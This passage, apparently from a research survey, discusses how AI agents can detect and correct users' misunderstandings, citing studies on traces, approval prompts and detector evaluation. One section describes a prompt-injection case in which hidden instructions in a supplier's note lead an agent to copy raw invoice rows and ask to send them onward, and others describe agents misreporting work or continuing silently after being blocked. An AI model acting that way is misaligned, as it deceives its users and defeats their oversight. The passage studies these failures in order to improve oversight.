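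The agent should then pause only the steps that depend on the fact the user may have wrong. In the trip example, these steps are paying for the flight and for a hotel on the same dates. The agent can keep comparing hotels because that doesn't commit the user to anything, though the work will be wasted if the boss refuses the trip.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this kind of partial pause for several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Its question stays open while it works, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, taking up their time with an answer, and delaying the task, so a question that the agent withdraws in time incurs only the notification penalty.

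An agent with plenty of other work left may do better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while it works. An agent booking a trip, for example, should raise a problem with the fare while it still has hotels to compare. When several agents have questions, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so it isn't enough for each agent to rate the urgency of its own.

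In this model the agent lacks a fact, but in a comprehension gap the user does, so the agent can't close the gap by searching. It may still be able to withdraw its question. For example, if a refundable fare under £600 comes back on sale, the agent can buy it and no longer needs to ask about the other fare.

The user also needs to know what is on hold. In Liang and colleagues' study, people lost track of whether the agent was working or waiting for them, and a partial pause could make this worse because the agent is working and waiting at the same time. A short status line would help, such as "Flight payment on hold. Still comparing hotels. Nothing bought yet." It should stay on the screen while the agent explains the problem.

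Designers must also decide what happens if the user doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, then displayed an apology and disappeared. This was safe because it didn't change the calendar. Similarly, an agent waiting to make a payment should keep waiting rather than treat silence as approval.

The fare may rise or sell out while the agent waits. The agent can reduce this risk by telling the user when the price expires, or by reserving the seat if the airline allows it for free. It could also ask at the start what to do if it can't reach the user. This matters most when doing nothing is harmful, for example if an insurance policy will lapse at midnight. If the user can cancel later, renewing the policy may be a better default than letting it lapse.

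When the user does answer, they may change the task, so the agent has to resume correctly from where it stopped. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a way to test this. The researchers record an agent completing a task on the web, replay the recording up to a chosen proportion of its steps, insert a new message from the user and let the agent continue.

### The case for fewer prompts

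Some developers think they can protect users better by asking them less. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is the experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 of the commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier would have allowed. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automatic check may be no check.

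Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people may use the two modes for different work and a language model graded the harm. Still, the case for automatic checks on long runs of routine commands is convincing.

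For the pause rule, this argument implies that prompts rarely repair a gap in understanding. Suppose a pause had only a 5% chance of repairing the trip user's gap, the same rate at which testers stopped dangerous commands late in a session. It would still save an expected £10.80, more than the £2 it costs. If only £50 were at stake, the expected saving would be £1, and the pause wouldn't be worthwhile. Needless prompts may also teach people to ignore the important ones, an effect the rule leaves out because it treats each pause separately.

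Removing routine prompts should therefore make the remaining pauses more useful. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. It approved routine actions automatically, about 90% of the time, and sent anything sensitive to a person for review.

However, checking an action doesn't show whether the user knows what the agent has done. A good check might block the £540 purchase because the user asked for a refundable fare. But if the user had asked only for a trip under £600 and assumed they could cancel it, the purchase would match their instructions. The request wouldn't reveal the false belief, so the system would have to find out what the user thought.

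Blocking an action can create a comprehension gap. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually either finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. If it finds another way, the user may not realize that the task is no longer going as they expected. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the user then has to start making decisions just when the agent has run into trouble, and needs to know what has happened before approving anything else.

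## Explaining again so that the user understands

A pause helps only if the explanation that follows corrects the user's mistake. An explanation that starts from what the user has wrong is better than a repeat of the trace or a summary of everything the agent has done. Those are easier to give, but the trip user already had a trace, and most of it covered things they didn't need to know.

### The smallest correction

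In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed this idea for AI planning systems. Earlier systems mostly explained a plan by showing that it was correct according to their own model of the task. The researchers call this a "soliloquy" and argue that it fails when the listener has a different model. They treat explanation as model reconciliation, in which the system suggests changes to the person's model until its plan is also the best in that model.

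*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a formal version. The robot has a plan `P` that is optimal in its own model. The person has a different idea of that model, `M_H`, in which `P` may look like a mistake. An explanation is a set of changes `E` such that:

`P is optimal in (M_H + E)`

Many sets of changes could satisfy this, including a complete account of everything the robot knows. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that Chakraborti and colleagues choose the smallest set.

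In the trip example, the user thinks a refundable fare is available for under £600, so a non-refundable one looks like a bad choice. If no other fare is under the limit, the agent could make its choice look sensible by telling the user one fact, that the refundable fare sold out. But the user would still think the agent hadn't bought anything. An explanation that meets the original definition answers the question "why this plan?", which the trip user hasn't asked.

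To close a comprehension gap, it makes more sense to look for the smallest set of facts that would lead the user to the decision they would make if they knew everything relevant:

`decision(user's beliefs + E) = decision(all the relevant facts)`

| Facts the agent gives | What the user would probably do |
|---|---|
| None | Wait for the boss, expecting to have spent nothing |
| It has bought a fare for £540 | Wait for the boss, expecting to cancel if necessary |
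| The only fare left is non-refundable | Tell the agent not to buy it |
| It has bought a fare for £540, and the airline won't refund it | Try to reach the boss now, and hold off on a hotel |

Only the last row leads to the right decision, so the smallest correction has two parts. This test also allows for a user who learns all the facts and still thinks the agent should have waited. An agent that kept explaining until its plan looked optimal would be trying to change that user's mind.

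Here are two replies to "hold that until my boss agrees":

| Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|
| "I compared 14 fares on three booking sites and chose the best option within your budget." | "I can't hold the flight, because I paid £540 for it while you were away." |
| "The refundable fare was no longer available." | "The refundable fare had sold out, and the airline won't refund this one." |
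| "Your booking is confirmed, and I'm now comparing hotels." | "If your boss refuses the trip, you will lose the £540. I won't pay for a hotel until you tell me to." |

Every sentence in the poor explanation is true, and a careful reader could work out from it that the agent has bought a non-refundable fare. But they would have to combine the second and third sentences, and someone who expects good news probably won't.

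There may be more than one smallest correction. "The airline won't refund this fare" and "you will lose £540 if your boss refuses" correct much the same belief, and counting facts doesn't show which is better. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites a study in which users valued such theoretically equivalent explanations differently. For the trip user, the second version is probably better because it applies the fact to their situation. An empirical follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), adds that even a system with a model of the user may have trouble applying that model, because people's abilities and preferences are hard to capture.

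### When the system has to guess what the user believes

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the user believes, and that estimate may be poor. One alternative is to let the user's questions guide the explanation. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's questions about alternatives into extra constraints on the planning problem. If the trip user asked "why not a refundable fare?", the agent could search only for refundable fares and report that the cheapest now costs £710, which would give the user something to decide. This doesn't help a user who thinks the agent has bought nothing, because they have no reason to ask.

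Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, infer the user's mistaken belief from the question. When a user asks why a wheelchair-mounted robot arm can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. The records may not cover cups at all, or the robot may not have detected this one or may not be able to grasp it yet. The model can also find that the robot could do what the user wants, which means the question rests on a mistake.

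The user can then correct the robot. If it refuses an action because its record shows the microwave as closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and the system changes the record. Similarly, if the trip user replies that the airline has just refunded them, the agent should check the booking again.

In a simulation based on 40 recorded situations, the system correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object and 79% of the cases in which a condition for an action wasn't met. Some of the failures came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, and adding a short glossary raised the 79% to 92%. An agent's records may contain many equally obscure names, such as airline fare codes. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

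### Three studies of agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

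In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, using the ordinary trace with its screenshots and summaries. One task was to add a pizza to an online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error.

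Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them found the right answer.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished answers. Each summary linked to annotated screenshots, and the full trace was still available:

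| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect which tasks were harder. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible, which may be why the flowchart did badly. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. In the trip example, a flowchart of "search, compare, buy" would seem sensible too.

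The final study compared the plain trace with a new display that combined the checklist and the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking its evidence icons took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Plain trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
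|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new display, people who found errors found them faster, overall accuracy barely changed, and people who missed errors were more confident that they were right. The display saved 41 seconds on errors that people caught, but only about 12 seconds across all answers.

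### What 12 people can settle

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

`g = c × (new average − old average) / pooled standard deviation`

The pooled standard deviation measures the typical spread of results within the two groups. The factor `c` is slightly below 1 and corrects for the fact that small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. When people caught an error, the difference was −41 seconds and the pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.67, and multiplying by `c` gives −0.65. The minus sign means people took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, in either direction.

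These results are uncertain. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the display might still help accuracy a lot. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 1,700 independent answers with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 77%. This experiment had 48 with each display, and they weren't independent because each person gave several.

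Of the three results, only the one for confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also calculated effects for several subsets of answers, which makes it more likely that one of them would stand out by chance. This result is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger study, but it is not strong evidence that such displays make people overconfident.

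The published averages work out to 13 of 24 errors caught with each display, so in this sample the new display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers. People wrongly rejected two of these with the plain trace and none with the new display.

The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers added the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this could have raised people's confidence. An agent could mislead the trip user in the same way if it put a tick beside "refundable" without checking the booking.

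### A diagram of the finished work

A comparison from September 2026 had more encouraging results. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a completed task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and lines show how data passed from one step to the next. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

Twenty people who used agents at least weekly each reviewed two or three finished tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. In every session they had the chat record, with the original request, a progress checklist and the results, and in some they also had the diagram. Every task contained a planted or selected error, and participants had to judge whether the agent had completed it successfully.

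| Measure | Chat record | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's main steps that people recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Tools that people recalled | 66% | 84% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Sessions in which people judged the result correctly | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The diagram helped most when the error affected the structure of the work. In one task, the request had mixed up which articles should go to the messaging app Slack and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people with the diagram judged the result correctly, compared with one of six without it. In another, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real location in Europe. The diagram showed that the agent had checked the CVs but not that the place didn't exist. Three of six people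 with the diagram judged that result correctly, compared with two of six without it.

People judged wrongly in both sessions where they looked only at the diagram, and in nine of the ten where they looked only at the output. When they compared sources, for instance by checking the request against the result, they were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose how to check, so part of this difference may come from more careful people doing more comparing.

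### Why the two studies differ

The results may conflict less than they seem to. The interval for accuracy in the Microsoft study is wide enough to include a large benefit, so chance could account for much of the difference.

The two studies also used different baselines. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants always had the full trace, and the new display mainly reorganised it. In Wu and colleagues' study, the diagram also added information missing from the chat record, such as the inputs and outputs of each step. Participants in the first study caught 54% of errors with the full trace. Those in the second were right in 65% of sessions with the diagram but only 30% with the chat record. The tasks differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the chat record was a weak baseline.

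The types of error probably mattered too. In the Microsoft study, people checked answers to factual questions, where one wrong price or unstated assumption can make the answer wrong even when the process is otherwise sensible. Such errors are closer to the fictional place in the CV, and the diagram did little to help with that one.

Finally, because every task in the diagram study had an error, someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. A diagram that only made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The Microsoft study included correct answers, so it could detect false alarms.

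A diagram might help the trip user if it showed a payment with no approval step before it. It would help less with the refund terms, which are a detail inside one box, so an explanation should state them directly.

### Approvals that state the combined consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of giving people more facts from the effect of organising those facts. It studies actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In the main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt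 gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers' approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action. It also has a sentence connecting the action to earlier events: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The sentence doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one. The screen links to the events that support the sentence.

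Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
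| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined consequence seems to have reduced unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The combined statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such actions with it and seven of 30 with the log.

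The statements in this experiment were always correct. In practice, software would have to generate them. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately and found that it detected 89% of violations. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to rely on it too much, and recommend testing whether people notice deliberate mistakes. The even split of safe and unsafe requests probably kept people more alert than they would be in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless.

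Suppose the £600 limit for the trip also covers the hotel. A prompt to pay £180 for a room looks reasonable, but the room and the £540 flight together come to £720. A better prompt would be "This room would bring the trip to £720, which is £120 over your limit. If your boss refuses the trip, you will lose the £540 flight." If the room is also non-refundable, the user would lose the full £720.

### Questions that make people examine a plan

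A clear explanation still fails if the user doesn't think about it. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people stop and reason before they continue. In an experiment posted in January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested whether these features help people judge an AI system's plans.

The 214 participants reviewed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group answered questions about assumptions, in which they picked a step and chose or wrote down what the AI system had assumed. Another answered what-if questions, in which they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither. Participants then gave feedback on the plan and draft, which showed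 whether they had noticed any error.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered what-if questions accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted faulty plans.

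A second analysis in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the first. After adjustment for individual differences, accuracy is 33% for the group with questions about assumptions and 52% for the group without questions. Accuracy is also higher on the tasks with errors, whereas in the main analysis it is lower. Right and wrong answers may be reversed in the second analysis, in which case the adjusted figures would be 67% and 48%. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the discrepancy. Their experiment favours questions about assumptions over what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that either is better than no questions.

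Questions about assumptions would suit the start of planning the trip. If the agent's plan included the step "book the cheapest fare under £600", the agent could ask what assumptions the user sees in it. The user might then realise that the plan no longer mentions refunds. Once the agent has bought the fare, a direct explanation is better, because the user needs the facts quickly.

### A procedure for explaining again

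These results suggest a procedure, although the evidence for its parts comes from different tasks and nobody in these studies tested them together:

1. Check the disputed fact at its source, in case the user is right and the record is wrong.
2. State the difference between what the user seems to believe and what is true, starting with whatever they have just asked for.
3. State the consequence for them, including the combined effect of earlier actions.
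4. List the choices they still have, and mention any important one they have lost.
5. Ask a question that they can answer only by using the explanation.

The good explanation in the trip example already covers the second and third steps. For the fourth, the agent could add, "You could try to reach your boss now, or I could find out whether the airline allows a change of date. I can't get the money back." It should offer only choices it has checked. Saying "You may be able to cancel" would bring back the false belief the agent has just corrected.

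The agent should also admit its part in the problem. The user asked for a refundable fare, so "you may have missed that the fare is non-refundable" would be unfair and irritating. A better reply is "I should have asked you before buying it," which is short and true. If the user replies that they understand but want their money back, the agent should stop explaining and help them complain to the airline or the company behind the agent.

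The fifth step is a form of teach-back. "How much will you lose if your boss refuses?" is a weak question, because the user can copy "£540" from the message above it. A better question changes the situation slightly: "Suppose I also book a £50 hotel room that you can cancel for free, and then your boss refuses the trip. How much will you lose?" The answer is still £540. Someone who answers "nothing" probably thinks they can cancel the flight as well. Someone who answers "£590" has understood the flight but not the hotel, which is a much less serious mistake.

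The agent can leave this question out for a cheap or reversible action. For an expensive one, if the user answers wrongly, the agent should explain again in different words. If the user still thinks they can cancel the flight, the agent could show them the airline's own fare conditions with the relevant line marked. If that fails too, a third explanation probably won't help, so the agent should keep the hotel payment on hold and give the user the airline's phone number.

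## How to evaluate detection and repair

To tell whether a system detects misunderstanding correctly, researchers need to know what users actually believed. Even a system that records a task accurately, checks for signs of misunderstanding and writes clear explanations could interrupt people who understand or miss people who don't. Researchers also need to test detection and explanation separately, because a good explanation will look useless if the system keeps giving it to the wrong people.

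### An experiment on detection

The trip is a convenient task because one fact, whether the fare is refundable, changes what a sensible user would do. In the experiment, each participant asks an agent to book a refundable trip for under £600 on a copy of a travel website, then spends ten minutes on unrelated work. Each participant has a £6 bonus that represents the £600 budget, so losing the fare would cost them £5.40. At the end, the researchers should pay everyone the full bonus and explain what they did, since they caused the problem.

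The agent pays £540 every time, so the price gives nothing away. Software assigns each participant at random to one of four versions:

| Fare the agent buys | What the participant sees on returning |
|---|---|
| Refundable | A message giving the price and the refund terms |
| Non-refundable | A message saying that the agent is comparing hotels, with the purchase only in the trace |
| Non-refundable | A message giving the price, with the refund terms in a closed panel |
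| Non-refundable | A message giving the price, the refund terms and what the participant could lose |

Participants then learn that their boss hasn't decided yet and type an instruction to the agent. At this checkpoint, the detector reads the log and the instruction, records how likely the participant is to have a comprehension gap, and identifies the fact they have wrong. It doesn't display an alert, because that would change the belief the researchers are about to measure.

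A blank screen then covers the agent's window, as in SAGAT, and the participant answers questions about what the agent has paid for, what cancelling would cost and what the agent will do next. The answers go into a file that the detector can't read.

Researchers use the probes to determine who has a gap, because people given the same version can differ. Some will open the trace and find the purchase, and some will skip a message that contains everything they need to know. The four versions make it likely that the study includes many people with gaps and many without, and researchers need those without gaps to count false alarms.

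A wrong answer shows a comprehension gap only if the misunderstanding matters to the user's decisions. After the probes, the researchers should reveal the facts and let participants revise their instruction. Someone who wrongly thought the fare was refundable, but wouldn't change their instruction after learning otherwise, doesn't have a gap. People may also revise an instruction because they have had longer to think, so participants who answered every probe correctly should get the same chance to revise.

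*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simpler review. Its simulated assistant proposed 11 actions that the task required and 7 that went too far. Participants then marked each action the assistant had carried out as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This kind of review would identify purchases that people object to, but wouldn't show whether they had understood those purchases.

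In the closest existing study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

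People fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. A study with only one task could have made people look either very bad or fairly good at fixing them, which is a good reason to use several tasks besides the trip.

Dissanayake and colleagues judged success mainly by whether participants fixed the defect, which isn't the same as understanding it. In four cases people recognised the defect but failed to fix it, and in five they produced output that exposed the defect but misread that output. Asking participants what the code did would have separated these cases.

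The researchers also compared participants' behaviour with the results, as someone building a detector would. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which may mean they were reading. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing did not reliably indicate whether they had fixed the defect. The typing result came from an analysis of 21 keyboard and cursor measures, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants before anyone builds a detector on it.

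### Scoring the detector

At each checkpoint the detector either raises an alert or stays silent, and the user either has a gap or doesn't. Three measures summarise the results:

`sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)`

`specificity = correct silences / (correct silences + false alarms)`

`precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)`

Sensitivity is the share of real gaps that the detector finds. Specificity is the share of users without a gap whom it leaves alone. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. Suppose a detector with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity runs at 1,000 checkpoints, and users have a gap at 100 of them:

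| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has a gap | 70 hits | 30 misses | 100 |
| User has no gap | 90 false alarms | 810 correct silences | 900 |

Only 70 of the 160 alerts are correct, so precision is 44%. The other 90 are false alarms. The detector wrongly flags one in ten of the users who understand, but there are nine times as many of them as users who don't.

Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because this detector is right at 880 checkpoints, while one that never raised an alert would be right at 900.

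This problem also arises with real data. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether models could tell when two people had different things in mind. They used recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route, and the two have slightly different maps. For each of 13,077 expressions, such as "the parked van", the model had to say whether both people currently meant the same landmark. The correct answer was yes in 72.1% of cases. The main model was given both maps and the conversation up to the end of that stage of the route, including what people said after the expression. It was right 73.7% of the time, barely better than always answering yes. It recognised 82% of the matches but only 52% of the mismatches.

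Without the maps, the same model recognised 68% of the mismatches. Li and colleagues think it mistook landmarks that both people could have meant for ones they had agreed on. A detector could make a similar mistake by treating a payment in the log as one the user knows about. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

An alert should count as a hit only if it identifies the right gap in the user's understanding. If the trip user doesn't know about the fare, a warning that they are confused about hotel dates won't help them. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) has a similar rule for agents that ask questions. An agent gets credit at an ambiguous checkpoint only if its question concerns the ambiguity, and the benchmark includes unambiguous checkpoints to count needless questions.

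### What happens when gaps are rarer

An experiment that deliberately causes gaps will contain more of them than ordinary use. Sensitivity and specificity may carry over if the users and gaps are similar, but precision won't. With the same detector and 1,000 checkpoints, precision changes as follows:

| Users with a gap | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
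| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The top row might describe people who have just returned to a purchase they never saw, and the bottom row people watching a routine task. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.1% to keep precision at 44% when only 10 users have a gap. Researchers should therefore measure how common gaps are in ordinary use before promising that most alerts will be right.

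A detector with low precision can still be useful. Suppose all 1,000 checkpoints come just before a purchase like the £540 fare, and 10 users have a gap. As in the earlier pause example, each interruption costs £2, and a pause has a 50% chance of preventing a £540 loss. Pausing every time would cost £2,000 and save an expected £2,700, for a net benefit of £700. Pausing only after an alert would cost £212 and save an expected £1,890, for a net benefit of £1,678, even though 93% of the alerts are wrong.

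This assumes that false alarms don't lead people to ignore later alerts. It also assumes that an average is a reasonable basis for the decision, which may be unfair to the three users whose gaps the detector missed.

### Calibration and lead time

A detector that gives probabilities should also be well calibrated. If it gives a 40% chance of a gap in the user's understanding at each of 100 checkpoints, there should be a gap at about 40 of them. A detector that treats overlapping signals as independent could fail this test by reporting 40% when the true figure is 23%.

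A detector also needs more than good calibration. If 10% of users have a gap in understanding, a detector that assigns every user a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the users who have a gap from those who don't. Mirsky and colleagues draw a similar distinction between expressed confidence and the ability to tell one's correct judgements from incorrect ones. They consider it an open challenge for agents to recognise when their interpretation of a person is too unreliable to act on.

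Calibration is easy to misread when researchers calculate it separately for users with and without a gap. In the map study, the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.09 for matches and 0.40 for mismatches. The larger difference doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because a model that always gave a 72% chance of a match would be well calibrated overall and still look badly overconfident on the mismatches. Researchers should group checkpoints by the probability the detector gave, then count the gaps in each group.

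Lead time is how long before an irreversible step the detector raises its alert:

`lead time = time of the irreversible step − time of the alert`

If the agent will pay for a hotel at 2:10 and the detector raises an alert at 2:07, the lead time is three minutes. That is enough if the alert pauses the payment automatically, but not if it only messages someone who takes ten minutes to reply. An alert after the payment has a negative lead time.

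An alert based on "hold that until my boss agrees" comes too late for the fare, so its lead time there is negative, but it can still help with the hotel. A study should therefore report two sensitivity figures: the share of all gaps that the detector found, and the share that it found early enough to prevent the loss. If 20 of the 70 hits in the invented case came too late, the first figure would be 70% and the second 50%.

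Even 100 gaps give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 70% sensitivity would run from about 60% to 78%, and it would be wider if each participant contributed several checkpoints. The researchers should also use a separate group of people to choose the probability that triggers an alert, because choosing it from the final results would make the detector look better than it is.

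### Testing the explanation separately

To test repair, researchers can use the version in which the agent buys a non-refundable fare and mentions only hotels. Every participant gets an explanation, or none, at the same point, whatever the detector reports. Software assigns them at random to:

- no explanation;
- a summary of the agent's steps;
- a correction stating the purchase, its terms and what the user could lose;
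- the same correction, followed by a teach-back question.

The researchers shouldn't probe these participants beforehand, because the questions might lead them to discover the purchase. They can instead probe another randomly assigned group at that point, without giving it an explanation, and use the results to estimate how many people in the other groups had a gap in understanding.

Afterwards, the researchers should measure understanding, decisions, confidence and time. They can test understanding with questions about a changed situation, like the earlier one about a hotel the user can cancel for free. They should ask some of these questions after a delay, because an explanation hasn't helped much if people forget it before the next payment.

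Decisions are harder to score because people have different preferences. One person might risk £540 because their boss usually agrees, while another might try to change the flight immediately. The researchers could recruit another group who know all the facts from the start, then see which explanation brings people's decisions closest to that group's.

Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer. A good explanation makes people more confident when they are right but not when they are wrong. The trace display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not meet this standard, since people who missed errors were more confident with it.

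Explanations also take up the time of people who already understood. The researchers should give the same explanations to some participants who have read the full message and check whether the extra text annoys them or makes them doubt a correct belief.

It makes sense to test the whole system only after testing its parts separately. The test should switch the system on for a random half of the participants. Parts that seem to work reasonably well separately can still achieve little together. If users have 100 gaps in understanding, the detector finds 50 in time and the explanation repairs half of those, the system closes 25. The final test should measure the money people lose and the time they spend, because false alarms could cancel out some of the benefit.

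### How existing studies measure understanding

Asking people to explain an agent's work can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues used this method in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) to test Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses when it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains each step, displays the formula and lets the user correct it before continuing. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes and then summarised them.

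After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that mentioned a step or result, a mechanism, a formula, an error, or a particular cell or value. The average count was 4.38 with Pista and 2.94 without it, a statistically significant difference. Participants completed about the same share of the work in both conditions, 53% with Pista and 50% without.

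This is reasonable evidence that people had more to say about the agent's work, but weaker evidence that they understood it better, because the codes record what an explanation mentions, so a fluent but mistaken one could score well. Pista also named and explained formulas as it worked, so people could repeat its words. One participant said that because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it.

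Questions with an answer key avoid rewarding mistaken explanations. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare a visual display of agents' traces with an existing dashboard. Eight people each examined two traces, one with each display, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace. The questions covered the agent's activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, its commands and its errors. The researchers varied which display came first and which trace went with it.

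People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, although one score of 50% with the dashboard accounted for some of the gap in accuracy. The results are promising but preliminary, because only eight people took part.

Participants could search the trace as they answered, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant information. The study therefore measured how easily people could look something up once they knew what to look for. The trip user doesn't know there is anything to look up, so a fairer test for that user would hide the trace, or leave it open without hinting that a purchase needs checking.

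A third approach is to measure what people do when an agent goes wrong. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct those actions once they were visible.

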